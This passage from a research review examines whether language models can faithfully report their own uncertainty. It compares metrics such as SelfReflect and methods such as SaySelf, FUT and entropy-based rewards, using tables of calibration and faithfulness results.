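To validate the metric, Kirchhof and colleagues took 3,000 questions from three datasets and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write summaries of known quality from a model's sampled answers. Good summaries covered the main possibilities and how likely each one was. Bad ones had the same style but different key facts. Almost-good ones contained nothing false about the samples but left out some possibilities or details.

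SelfReflect was compared with several other metrics, including a judge whose prompt was modeled on the one by Xu and colleagues. The table shows how often each metric gave the better summary a better score.

| Comparison | SelfReflect | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| Good or almost good | 93.2% | 47.3% |
| With details or without | 93.1% | 59.9% |
| All options with likelihoods in words, or only the most common answer | 85.3% | 19.4% |
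| All options with likelihoods in words, or as a plain list | 72.8% | 34.6% |
| All options with percentages, or as a plain list | 80.1% | 35.1% |

The prompted judge recognized summaries with wrong facts almost perfectly but was no help in detecting omissions. This is a serious weakness in a test of rationales, because a rationale can easily leave out an alternative without the user noticing. GPT-4's 0.89 correlation doesn't rule out the same weakness, since a judge can agree closely with people on a mixture of mostly easy cases and still fail on the subtle ones.

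However, the comparison does not prove that GPT-4 had this weakness, because the prompted judge was Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model. Its prompt also includes an example in which a summary omits one of the possibilities and still receives 8 out of 10, which may have led it to overlook omissions. The judge gives whole-number scores, so two similar summaries will often tie, and a tie appears to count as a failure. Some of the figures below 50 percent may therefore reflect ties rather than a preference for the worse summary.

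Since Gemini wrote the summaries, the metric might have been responding to Gemini's style. Kirchhof and colleagues therefore wrote summaries for another 334 questions by hand. SelfReflect ranked the good summary above the almost-good one in 94.6 percent of cases, compared with 54.2 percent for the prompted judge.

When Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 4 and Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Qwen 2.5 7B as the judge, each told good summaries from almost-good ones at least 93 percent of the time, and no judge did better on answers it had sampled itself. This is an advantage over GPT-4's ratings. The judge never rates the summary, and any prior knowledge of Australian prime ministers affects its predictions whether it is given the summary or the samples. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, however, was too small to tell good summaries from bad ones.

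### Agreement with people

In a separate study, people read ten answers that Phi 4 had given to a question, along with two summaries, and chose the summary that fit the answers better. The study used 200 questions, and five people rated each pair of summaries. It compared four kinds of summary: a good one by Gemini, a bad one by Gemini, Phi 4's greedy answer, and one that Phi 4 wrote after reasoning about the possible answers without seeing the samples.

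Kirchhof and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.690 between SelfReflect and the raters' majority choice, 0.517 between the prompted judge and the majority choice, and 0.723 among individual raters.

| Pair of summaries | SelfReflect | Prompted judge | Between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad | 0.990 | 0.940 | 0.988 |
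| Bad and greedy | 0.850 | 0.920 | 0.906 |
| Good and greedy | 0.489 | −0.063 | 0.441 |
| Good and reasoned | 0.599 | −0.015 | 0.636 |
| Greedy and reasoned | 0.329 | 0.267 | 0.452 |

Here too, the prompted judge failed when neither summary was plainly wrong. A user of SaySelf has to judge whether the added text describes the samples better than the bare answer does, and the closest comparison to this is between a good summary and a greedy answer. People agreed only moderately with each other on that comparison, so no metric could have matched them closely.

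To qualify, the raters also had to choose correctly in at least 80 percent of cases on a test with summaries that the researchers had built to be good, nearly good or bad. This kept out careless raters, but it also selected people who shared the researchers' idea of a good summary. The study therefore shows that SelfReflect captures this idea well, but not that untrained users would prefer the same summaries.

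The prompted judge did slightly better than SelfReflect in one setting, multiple-choice questions. There, a summary can state exact percentages for A, B, C and D, so Kirchhof and colleagues could calculate how far these were from the actual shares. They then checked how well each metric ranked several summaries of the same question. The average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.76 for the prompted judge and 0.65 for SelfReflect. Of the two models tested, only Gemma 3 12B showed a difference (0.80 versus 0.66). For Qwen 2.5 7B, both correlations were 0.56.

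For comparing methods, averages over many questions matter more than individual scores. When Kirchhof and colleagues averaged over the whole multiple-choice dataset, both metrics ranked the types of summary correctly. A prompted judge may therefore be good enough to check stated percentages, but SelfReflect has a clear advantage for free text with details and alternatives.

### Limits of the metric

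SelfReflect does not penalize length. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that pasting all 50 sampled answers together would probably get an excellent score, although the result would be impractical to read. They recommend reporting the length of summaries next to the score. Reporting length matters when comparing SaySelf with methods that have no length restriction, because SaySelf's rationales are supposed to be short.

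The metric doesn't measure whether a summary is factually correct either. In the Australian example, "Edmund Deakin" should be "Alfred Deakin", but a summary that corrected the name would make the model's answers harder to predict. Kirchhof and colleagues expect faithful summaries to become more accurate as larger models reproduce their training data more closely.

A score is also hard to interpret by itself. People who could see the samples while writing their summaries scored 0.090 on Qwen 2.5 72B's answers, so a perfect score of zero is not a realistic target. Scores on individual questions are noisy. The metric ranks a good summary below a slightly worse one on roughly 5 percent of questions, so Kirchhof and colleagues recommend averaging over 1,000 questions.

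SelfReflect tests whether a text conveys which answers the model gives and how often. A rationale like SaySelf's is also meant to explain why the model is unsure, and the largest gap in the test is that it doesn't directly check those reasons. The remark about confusing Kristen Bell's voice acting with her on-screen roles would probably worsen the score only slightly, because it hardly changes which names the judge predicts. None of the validation studies added an invented reason to an otherwise good summary, so it is unknown whether doing so would affect the score.

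Testing a stated reason would require changing the information given to the model and sampling again. If the doubt in the "Sky High" example is about which actress appeared in the film, giving the model her name should make most of its answers agree. Telling it whom each actress married should have much less effect. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Kirchhof and colleagues ran such an experiment.

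## Do finetuned models learn to report their own uncertainty or only the form of such reports?

A model finetuned on rationales may have learned how its own answers vary, or only which doubts usually go with which questions. Its reports on the training questions would look similar in either case. On new questions, a model that has learned only these associations will name plausible alternatives that rarely appear among its own samples.

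### Finetuning on summaries of a model's own samples

Kirchhof and colleagues test this directly in *SelfReflect*. They finetuned Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, on 10,000 summaries of sampled answers. A model with the samples in its prompt wrote the summaries, while the finetuned model had to produce them from the question alone. They trained one version on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and another on TriviaQA. The table gives SelfReflect scores multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better. An epoch is one pass through the 10,000 examples, and the rows without finetuning show the model's plain greedy answer.

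| Training | Training questions | New questions, same dataset | Questions from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Natural Questions) | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| 5 epochs | 90 | 92 | 96 |
| 20 epochs | 87 | 93 | 98 |
| None (TriviaQA) | 98 | 95 | 94 |
| 5 epochs | 96 | 96 | 92 |
| 20 epochs | 92 | 98 | 94 |

Longer training kept improving the scores on the training questions, by 6 points in both versions, but hardly helped on new questions and often hurt. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the model memorized individual summaries instead of learning a general way to access its answer distribution. (Their table marks the later changes on new TriviaQA questions as improvements, but the scores themselves rose, so the minus signs are probably misprints.)

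The one exception is that after five epochs, the score on new Natural Questions items fell from 94 to 92, an improvement, in both versions, including the one trained on TriviaQA. This is probably more than noise, because one of the other runs used a setting under which the standard training formula leaves the model unchanged, and its scores stayed within a point of the original.

But a gain that appears whichever dataset the model was trained on doesn't require self-knowledge. A model that hedged more on every question would do better where samples often disagree and worse where they mostly agree. That fits the results, since both versions got slightly worse on new TriviaQA questions, and samples from the models in the study usually agreed more often on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions.

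The researchers also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred text more probable relative to a rejected one, here the summary over the greedy answer. Scores worsened by up to 3 points, and by 4 to 7 points at a higher learning rate. Adding DPO after supervised finetuning never improved on supervised finetuning alone.

The choice of rejected texts may explain part of this. They were plain answers that listed no alternatives, so the model can satisfy the objective by listing any alternatives, whether correct or invented. Rejected texts in the same style as the summaries but with the wrong alternatives would have made the accuracy of the alternatives matter.

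### Single responses without finetuning

Prompting did no better when Kirchhof and colleagues asked 16 instruction-tuned models to summarize all their possible answers in one response, either directly or after reasoning about the possibilities. The table shows results for five of the models, averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA (a set of obscure factual questions).

| Model | Questions on which samples agree | Plain answer | Direct summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary with ten samples in the prompt |
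|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17% | 94 | 94 | 92 | 87 |
| Ministral 8B | 25% | 107 | 106 | 105 | 101 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 50% | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

The largest improvement over a plain answer was 2 points, which only three of the 16 models achieved. The paper's claim that no single-response method beat the plain answer is therefore slightly too strong, but the larger models clearly did worse when they tried to describe their uncertainty. The last column helps explain this, because the same models wrote better summaries once they could read ten of their own answers. They were therefore able to write a summary but mostly lacked the information to put in it.

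Unnecessary hedging explains only some of the damage. A plain answer is the best summary when all the samples agree, but on SimpleQA the samples of Qwen2.5 72B agreed on only 18 percent of questions, and its summaries still scored 4 to 5 points worse than its plain answers. Many of the alternatives it named must therefore have been the wrong ones.

Models trained to reason at length also failed to beat plain answers. When the models reasoned and then summarized, Qwen3 32B's score worsened from 93 to 96 and Qwen3 8B's from 103 to 104. QwQ 32B and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did much worse, at 105 and 108 against 96. These two comparisons are less informative because the researchers could not switch off either model's reasoning, so they tested its summaries against the distribution of answers sampled from Qwen2.5 32B. The Qwen3 comparisons are also imperfect, because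 the models reasoned before summarizing but not when giving the sampled answers, and reasoning may change which answers a model considers likely.

Kirchhof and colleagues also checked whether Qwen2.5 72B's summaries at least hedged on the questions where its sampled answers conflicted. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each summary offered several options and whether the answers in each set of samples conflicted. The percentages below are calculated from the published shares.

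| Dataset | Several options listed when samples agree | Several options listed when samples conflict |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58% | 81% |
| Natural Questions | 71% | 80% |
| SimpleQA | 91% | 88% |
| All three | 67% | 85% |

Using the presence of several options to predict whether the samples conflict would give an AUROC of (1 + 0.85 − 0.67) / 2 = 0.59. Part of this weak signal comes from differences between the datasets. The model hedged most on SimpleQA, where conflicts were most common, but within SimpleQA its hedging was unrelated to whether its samples conflicted. The model seems to have responded to how obscure a question looked. TriviaQA is the only dataset on which it distinguished conflicting samples from consistent ones to a useful degree.

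In two published examples, the model's summary included answers that appeared in none of the samples shown. When asked which University of Puerto Rico campus the politician Nydia Velázquez had taught at, the model answered Río Piedras in all ten samples. Its summary added Mayagüez and Cayey, two other campuses of the same university that anyone might guess. When asked when the Colombian town of Valdivia was founded, the model gave dates ranging from 1616 to 1886. Its summary rightly expressed doubt but offered two dates in 1679, a year that appears in none of the ten answers.

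Such guesses can still help a user, because a list of plausible alternatives sometimes contains the correct answer even when it misdescribes the model's uncertainty. On Natural Questions, a model judge found the correct answer in 74.1 percent of the summaries written after reasoning, compared with 71.3 percent of the plain answers.

### How this bears on SaySelf

*SelfReflect* cites SaySelf as one of the richest ways to express a model's uncertainty, but its finetuning experiment did not reproduce SaySelf's training.

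| | SaySelf | SelfReflect's finetuning experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| Questions | 90,000 before filtering | 10,000 |
| Sampled text | reasoning chains, temperature 1.2 | answers, temperature 1 |
| Author of the summaries | GPT-4 | a model given the samples |
| Reinforcement learning | yes | no |
| Test of the text | GPT-4's ratings | SelfReflect score |

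Several of these differences could favor SaySelf. With many more questions, memorizing individual summaries becomes harder and learning a general rule becomes more useful. The reinforcement learning stage also rewards confidence that matches the outcome, although it doesn't reward accurate rationales. But GPT-4 may have written about confusions with no counterpart in Mistral 7B, and a model can learn only the form of such text. The negative result for Qwen3 8B therefore doesn't show that SaySelf's rationales are unfaithful.

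SaySelf's positive results don't show that its rationales are faithful. Xu and colleagues never compared rationales on training questions with rationales on new ones, which would have revealed memorization. GPT-4's ratings are also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a similar judge missed omissions that the SelfReflect metric detected.

Both sets of findings could be correct. A confidence score requires only an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, while a faithful rationale must also name the particular alternatives. A model could learn to give low scores to questions about the founding dates of small towns, and do well on AUROC, without any information about which dates it would give. Likewise, Cacioli's control with shuffled labels shows that the labels carried information about the questions, but the model may have predicted them without consulting its own state.

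### Self-knowledge or general knowledge about questions and models

One can separate the two by checking whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts other models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran this check on behavior instead of factual answers. They measured, for instance, how often each of 12 models abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, then asked the models to predict such rates across nine evaluations.

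The models' predictions of their own behavior had a correlation of only +0.04 with what they actually did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to +0.24, but asking them to predict the behavior of "capable AI agents in general" instead gave +0.28. A model's predictions about itself correlated at +0.27 with its own behavior and at +0.25 with that of other models. The reports contained some information, but almost none of it was specific to the model giving them.

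One of their evaluations, closely related to calibration, measured each model's accuracy on different exam subjects. Only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to a model, because models largely do badly on the same subjects. A model can therefore give accurate confidence estimates on such material with very little self-knowledge.

Blandfort and Pawar also finetuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models got better at predicting the kind of behavior they were trained on, but the improvement did not transfer broadly. Training also changed that behavior, so the new reports partly described the model as it was before training. SaySelf has the same problem, as the "Sky High" example showed.

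Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe directions in the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, such as one that becomes active on the names of cities. The models received a direction as input and had to describe what activates it. To measure how much memorizing could achieve, the researchers also looked up the most similar direction in the training data and reused its description.

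On directions left out of training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions, while the lookup scored 58.5, so finetuning taught the model more than a set of stored examples. Qwen3 8B, trained to describe the same Llama directions, scored 70.3. The gap between the two models was much larger on complete activations, a type of input absent from training, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 and Qwen3 8B scored 21.1 on a different scale. However, the older Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B about as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model.

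*SelfReflect*'s task is harder in one respect, because the model isn't given the relevant part of its own state. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) comes closer to a report made from the question alone. It finetuned Qwen3 8B on 500 prompts to produce randomly assigned first or second words, then asked the model a kind of question not included in the training, such as "What will my first word likely be?" The model learned to name the assigned words, so training on behavior can carry over to statements about that behavior.

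The test did restrict the output to the 50 possible words, but a model can pass it simply by treating the question about the prompt as if it were the prompt and giving the word it would have given anyway. That works for a single word but not for a distribution. A model that answers "Vienna" and reports "Vienna" has described one sample, and this procedure does not reveal that it would answer "Budapest" in three out of ten samples.

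Blandfort and Pawar suggest that some reports are easier to learn because the information they require is present in a single computation. When a model processes a prompt, its computation contains information about how it will respond, so finetuning can connect a report to that information. No single computation contains a rate across many situations, so the model can only memorize it. By this reasoning, the distribution over short answers should be fairly accessible, because the model computes probabilities for both Vienna and Budapest when it writes the city. When the model reasons first, the split between answers results from choices spread over hundreds of tokens, so SaySelf's task would be harder than the one on which Qwen3 8B failed.

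A single chain contains some information about uncertainty. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token of a chain and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the final answer would be correct. On GSM8K, the AUROC reached 0.807 for a small Qwen2.5 model, and the method reached 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct chains than in incorrect ones. On a set of logic puzzles, the same Qwen model's AUROC was only 0.519, so the signal is unreliable. The classifier also received the measurements directly, whereas a model writing a rationale would have to put that information into words.

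A model's uncertainty reports can generalize even if the model doesn't examine its own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses how one model distinguishes names it knows from names it doesn't. A separate circuit can do this without such examination, and that is adequate for a user who wants a warning. The circuit would probably signal that a film title is unfamiliar, but it would not list the directors the model might name.

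### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would keep the model, the questions and the sampling temperature fixed and vary what the two studies did differently. Researchers could sample 50 answers to each of 90,000 questions and have both the model and a larger model summarize the answers to each question. They could then train eight copies of the model, one for each combination of summary writer, number of summaries (10,000 or 90,000) and training method (with or without reinforcement learning). Each copy would describe its answers to at least 1,000 new questions from the same dataset and 1,000 from another, and the SelfReflect metric would score the descriptions. Repeating each training run would show whether differences of 2 points are larger than the variation between runs.

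Three further comparisons would show what the models had learned. One requires a copy of the model trained on the same summaries, shuffled among the questions. The other two require a second model and should use questions on which the two models' samples differ, because otherwise a model could do well using general knowledge alone.

| Comparison on new questions | Learned only the format | Learned which alternatives are generally plausible | Learned its own uncertainty |
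|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly matched or shuffled training summaries | no difference | matched better | matched better |
| Fit to its own samples or to the second model's | no difference | no difference | own better |
| Describing the first model: the model itself or the second model, given the same training | no difference | no difference | the model itself better |

The last comparison should run in both directions, since one of the models may be better at learning the task. The evaluation also needs to score the reports against fresh samples from both the original model and the trained one, because a report that fits only the original doesn't describe the model that produced it.

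The reinforcement learning stage should reward the alternatives in the report. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) offer a starting point in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. They trained Qwen3 8B to list several distinct answers in one response, each with a confidence. On HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, the lists contained 0.27 correct answers per question, compared with 0.22 for separate samples from a model trained to give one answer and a confidence. The lists also used about a third as many tokens. A model can therefore learn to produce several alternatives without repeated sampling and apply this skill to test questions.

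But Puri and colleagues reward answers for being correct, so their models learn what might be true and not what they themselves would say. To reward faithfulness, one could draw a fresh answer B from a copy of the original model after each report and compute

R = Σ [m<sub>i</sub> − (q<sub>i</sub> − m<sub>i</sub>)²],

where q<sub>i</sub> is the stated probability of the i-th listed answer, and m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that answer matches B and 0 otherwise. If the original model gives the i-th answer with probability π<sub>i</sub>, the expected reward is

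Σ [π<sub>i</sub>² − (q<sub>i</sub> − π<sub>i</sub>)²].

This is highest when the model lists the most frequent answers and states how often each occurs. The calculation is the same as for RLCR, with agreement in place of correctness. The copy has to stay frozen because, if B came from the model in training, the model could earn the maximum by always giving the same answer. Its reports would then be faithful only because it no longer had any uncertainty to describe.

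### Can a rationale say why the model is unsure?

A rationale could list the right alternatives in the right proportions and still give the wrong reason for the doubt, because comparing chains shows what varies between them but not necessarily why. Suppose six chains name one director and end in Vienna, while four name another and end in Budapest. The model might be unsure who directed the film, which is the obvious explanation, or something else in the question might have made it lean toward one city or the other and write down whichever director fit. The ten chains would look the same in both cases.

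Adding the first director's name to the question and sampling again, as in the test suggested for "Sky High", would distinguish the two explanations. If the answers still split 6–4, doubt about the director did not cause the split. SaySelf's data contains no such tests, so GPT-4 inferred each cause given there.

The chains can also omit the cause of an answer. Li and colleagues discuss a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. The models failed to mention the hint in their reasoning even when it determined their answer. If a hint shifts some samples toward option B but every chain justifies its choice with facts about the subject, a comparison of the chains will show a disagreement about those facts. A more careful summary would not reveal the hint's influence, because the chains don't mention it.

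Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using methods that make chains more faithful. A model's answer may not always depend on the meaning of its chain. Grünefeld and colleagues point to evidence that models can improve even when trained on chains whose steps make no sense, and note that the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards the answer, not the validity of the steps. Even if the chains were perfectly faithful, GPT-4 would still have to guess why one chain's steps differed from another's.

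Li and colleagues avoided guessing by training on measured effects. For each multiple-choice question, they ran Qwen3 8B with and without a line such as "Hint: A" and recorded whether its answer changed. They then finetuned the model to predict both whether the hint would change its answer and what it would answer without the hint. They balanced the data so that the hint changed the answer in about half the examples.

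| Model predicting the effect on Qwen3 8B | Completely correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 83.4% |

Without training, Qwen3 8B predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time, so asking a model what influenced it would have been badly misleading. Training fixed most of this, and Qwen3 8B's lead over Llama suggests that it used some information about itself. The lead may also reflect Llama being worse at exam questions, but the researchers report that models generally explain themselves better than other models explain them, even when the roles are swapped. In a similar test, they replaced part of Qwen3 8B's activations and asked how the output would change. Qwen3 8B scored 64.0 percent with training and 5.0 percent without it, while Llama scored 54.1 percent.

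This success was on a narrower task than writing a rationale. The possible cause was always a hint in a known position, and the model had to predict its effect instead of finding a cause among many. The finetuned model also predicted the behavior of the original model, which the researchers kept fixed, rather than its own. Still, the result is useful to compare with *SelfReflect*'s finetuning, where the model had to reproduce a whole summary, much of which depended on wording. Here, each training text stated a single measured fact about how the model behaves.

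The same approach could supply the reasons in a rationale. Researchers would take candidate causes from the chains, such as who the director was or where each director was born, add the relevant fact to the question, and sample again. The training text would name the fact that made the answers agree most. With three candidates per question and 20 samples for each, SaySelf's 90,000 questions would need another 5.4 million samples, on top of the nine million it already used. Facts that no chain mentions, such as a hint, would have to come from the question.

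Testing such reasons requires cases where the cause is known. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) proposes five questions to ask after deliberately altering a model's computation: whether anything changed, how sure the model is of that, where the change occurred, what kind of thing changed, and what the model lost. The paper scores each ability separately and warns that measures of textual similarity give "credit for sounding right". *U-Space* (2026) instead looks for where and why uncertainty arises by analyzing a single response, without relying on the model's own account. A written rationale could be scored just as strictly by the share of questions on which resolving the reason it names makes the model's answers agree.

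## Is agreement among samples enough, without a written comparison?

Because faithful rationales are difficult to learn and test, several research groups keep the repeated sampling but drop the written comparison. They measure how much a model's sampled answers agree, then finetune the model to express this agreement as a hedge or a number in a single response. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025), an early example, groups sampled answers by meaning, converts each group's share into a calibrated probability, and trains the model to add a label such as "high confidence". If such training works on new questions, it gives more reason to doubt SaySelf's ablation without rationales.

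### Hedges that match the samples

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) introduce Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT) in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They sample ten answers to each question and compute, for each answer, the share of the other nine that do not contradict it. A fixed table converts this share into one of nine hedges, from "impossible" (up to 10 percent) through "possible" (40 to 55 percent) to "certain" (above 90 percent). The model then trains on all ten hedged answers.

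In the film director example, each "Vienna" sample matches five of the other nine, so its hedge is "likely". Each "Budapest" sample matches two, so its hedge is "unlikely". The one "Prague" sample matches none, so the model learns to write that it is impossible that the director was born in Prague.

SaySelf's supervised data contains only correct answers, including some that the model rarely gave, so training on it pushes the model toward those answers. FUT avoids both problems by training on every sample. Its examples include wrong answers with their own hedges, and training on them should not change how often the model gives each answer. When Eikema and colleagues grouped new samples by meaning, the answer distributions before and after training hardly differed.

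They trained two OLMo 2 models and Tülu 3 8B on 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult factual dataset. In one version, another model inserted the hedge into the sentence. In the other, a template added a separate sentence after it, such as "It is likely." The table shows the results for OLMo 2 13B. Faithfulness is Yona and colleagues' score, on which a model that never hedges gets about 0.5.

| OLMo 2 13B | Faithfulness: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
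|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| FUT, hedge woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| FUT, hedge appended | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

The improvement was almost as large on the two datasets not used in training. It was less consistent across models, since Tülu 3 with appended hedges scored 0.59, no better than with a prompt. Accuracy was up to 3.6 points lower than with the plain prompt, a loss the researchers call minor. Compared with the prompt asking for hedges, which is a fairer baseline, the loss reached 6.9 points on Natural Questions.

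The accuracy check also marks as correct any response that contains the reference answer, so "It is impossible that X directed the film" passes if X did direct it. The version with woven-in hedges used "impossible" for 34 percent of its PopQA answers and "almost impossible" for another 20 percent. A reader would take these as denials, but the samples show only that the model has no stable answer, which "my best guess is X, but I don't know" would express better. The faithfulness score does not distinguish these wordings, because both convey low confidence in X.

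In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) use more natural wording. They sample ten answers to each question, measure how widely the meanings vary, and assign the question to one of five confidence levels. GPT-5 and three other large models write sentences for each level, with phrases such as "I'm pretty sure" or "My best guess is", and refusals for the lowest. The researchers train Qwen3 8B on 200 SimpleQA questions, with 40 sentences for each, and test it on the remaining SimpleQA questions and on another dataset, NQ-Open.

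| Qwen3 8B | SimpleQA: ECE | SimpleQA: AUROC | NQ-Open: ECE | NQ-Open: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.778 | 0.479 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Prompt asking for hedges | 0.715 | 0.663 | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Finetuned | 0.755 | 0.577 | 0.284 | 0.733 |
| Variation among ten samples | 0.486 | 0.749 | 0.388 | 0.725 |

On NQ-Open, one response from the finetuned model separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as ten samples did. On SimpleQA, where the training questions came from, just asking for hedges worked better. Some of the AUROC gain may come from learning to decline, because the researchers count a refusal as zero confidence when computing AUROC. They leave refusals out of the ECE. They compare calibration and ranking but not accuracy.

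An effect on accuracy is quite possible, because the large models wrote their sentences using the answer key. An ECE of 0.78 from a model that seldom hedges means it got most SimpleQA questions wrong. Many training examples must therefore pair an answer that Qwen3 rarely or never gave with a hedge that describes its other answers, as in SaySelf's "Sky High" example.

### Numerical targets

Readers disagree about what hedges mean. Tao and colleagues consider both 30 and 70 percent reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". A numerical score avoids this ambiguity. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give their most frequent answer, right or wrong, with a confidence score. The target score is the typical accuracy of answers with the same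 level of agreement. If answers shared by 60 percent of samples are right 45 percent of the time, the target is about 0.45.

Finetuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced ECE by an average of 0.57 and raised AUROC by 0.17 on new questions from the three training datasets. Accuracy rose by an insignificant 0.01. The models also improved on medical, legal and truthfulness questions, but by less.

The largest improvement was on GSM8K, where ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. But an overconfident model can only have an ECE of 0.75 if its accuracy is at most 25 percent, which is very low for GPT-4.1-mini on grade-school math. The model was presumably answering without writing out its steps, so the result supports training on agreement among short answers more than training on agreement among reasoning chains.

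Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training on confidence scores did not reliably improve these choices, or vice versa. A model with general access to its own uncertainty should be able to use it for both tasks. Training on both together gave broader gains.

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, use reinforcement learning instead. They convert sampled responses into embeddings, compute an entropy that rises as the embeddings spread out, and rescale it into a probability of error using questions with known answers. Qwen2.5 7B then receives a question with an answer it gave earlier, reasons about its uncertainty, and states a probability u that the answer is wrong. The reward is

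R = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|),

where t is the rescaled entropy. Any report within 0.05 of the target earns the maximum.

Unlike SaySelf's linear reward, this reward does not favor extreme reports. The target can be a value such as 0.4, in which case reporting 0.4 gives the highest reward. The researchers compared this reward with a Brier reward based on whether each answer was correct.

| Qwen2.5 7B | ECE: TriviaQA and Natural Questions | AUROC | ECE: GSM8K (not in training) | AUROC |
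|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy reward | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The model learned to rank answers about equally well with either reward. The entropy target produced better calibrated scores, especially on GSM8K, where the Brier reward left the model worse calibrated than before training. This result is promising but comes from a single model. The training need not change accuracy, because the model answers first and the software can switch on the trained parameters only for the uncertainty estimate.

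In this method, the model writes about its uncertainty, but the reward depends only on the final number. The target is also the same for every answer to a given question, so the model should report the same uncertainty after "Prague" as after "Vienna". FUT, by contrast, hedges those two answers very differently.

### Why one response does not fix the target

All these methods need a group of samples for each training question. *SAGE* (Shi, Zhang and Ye, 2026) gives an argument for why. Suppose a question has four possible answers and the model responds with A. In one case, its probabilities for the four answers are 0.90, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03. In another, they are 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Any rule that sets the uncertainty target from the question and response alone must give both cases the same target. But the entropies of the two distributions are 0.31 and 0.99, on a scale where 0 means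 one certain answer and 1 means four equally likely ones. Comparing a preferred response with a rejected one does not help, because both distributions could have produced the same pair.

The argument is sound for a single question, but it does not rule out learning from single comparisons across many questions. Suppose training checks the stated confidence against one further sample, counting 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. After A, the next sample agrees 90 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second, so the average squared penalty is lowest when the stated confidence matches those figures. Each label is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the agreement rate. ConfTuner's training similarly used one response per question, but with the answer key instead of a further sample.

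Shi and colleagues go too far when they also direct the argument at supervised finetuning, because FUT is supervised finetuning and its hedges come from ten samples. Whether the argument applies depends on how researchers compute the target, not on which training method they use.

Agreement among samples can be measured in more than one way. Shi and colleagues object to using only the share of the most frequent answer, because it is the same for six As and four Bs as for six As and one each of B, C, D and E. Entropy distinguishes the two groups. But if the model answers A, 60 percent of the samples agree with it in both cases, so the share is adequate as a measure of confidence in A. The groups differ in what else might be true, and a single number conveys that poorly. A sentence could name B as the alternative in the first case and say that the remaining answers were scattered in the second.

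Entropy based on embeddings shares a weakness with SaySelf's clusters, since responses with different answers can look nearly identical. SAGE therefore multiplies the similarity of two responses by a factor c when their final answers differ, with c set to 0.8. For K responses, the target is

H = −(1 / log K) Σ λ<sub>i</sub> log λ<sub>i</sub>,

where λ<sub>i</sub> are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by K. If all the responses are alike, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and H is 0. If they have nothing in common, H is 1. For two responses with a text similarity of 0.95 and different answers, H is 0.17 without the correction, 0.53 with c = 0.8 and 1 with c = 0.

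Under this formula, increasing c cannot raise the target. But the average target that Shi and colleagues report for a set of math problems rises from 0.19 at c = 0 to 0.47 at c = 1. Their code probably computes something other than the printed formula, so it is unclear which target produced the results.

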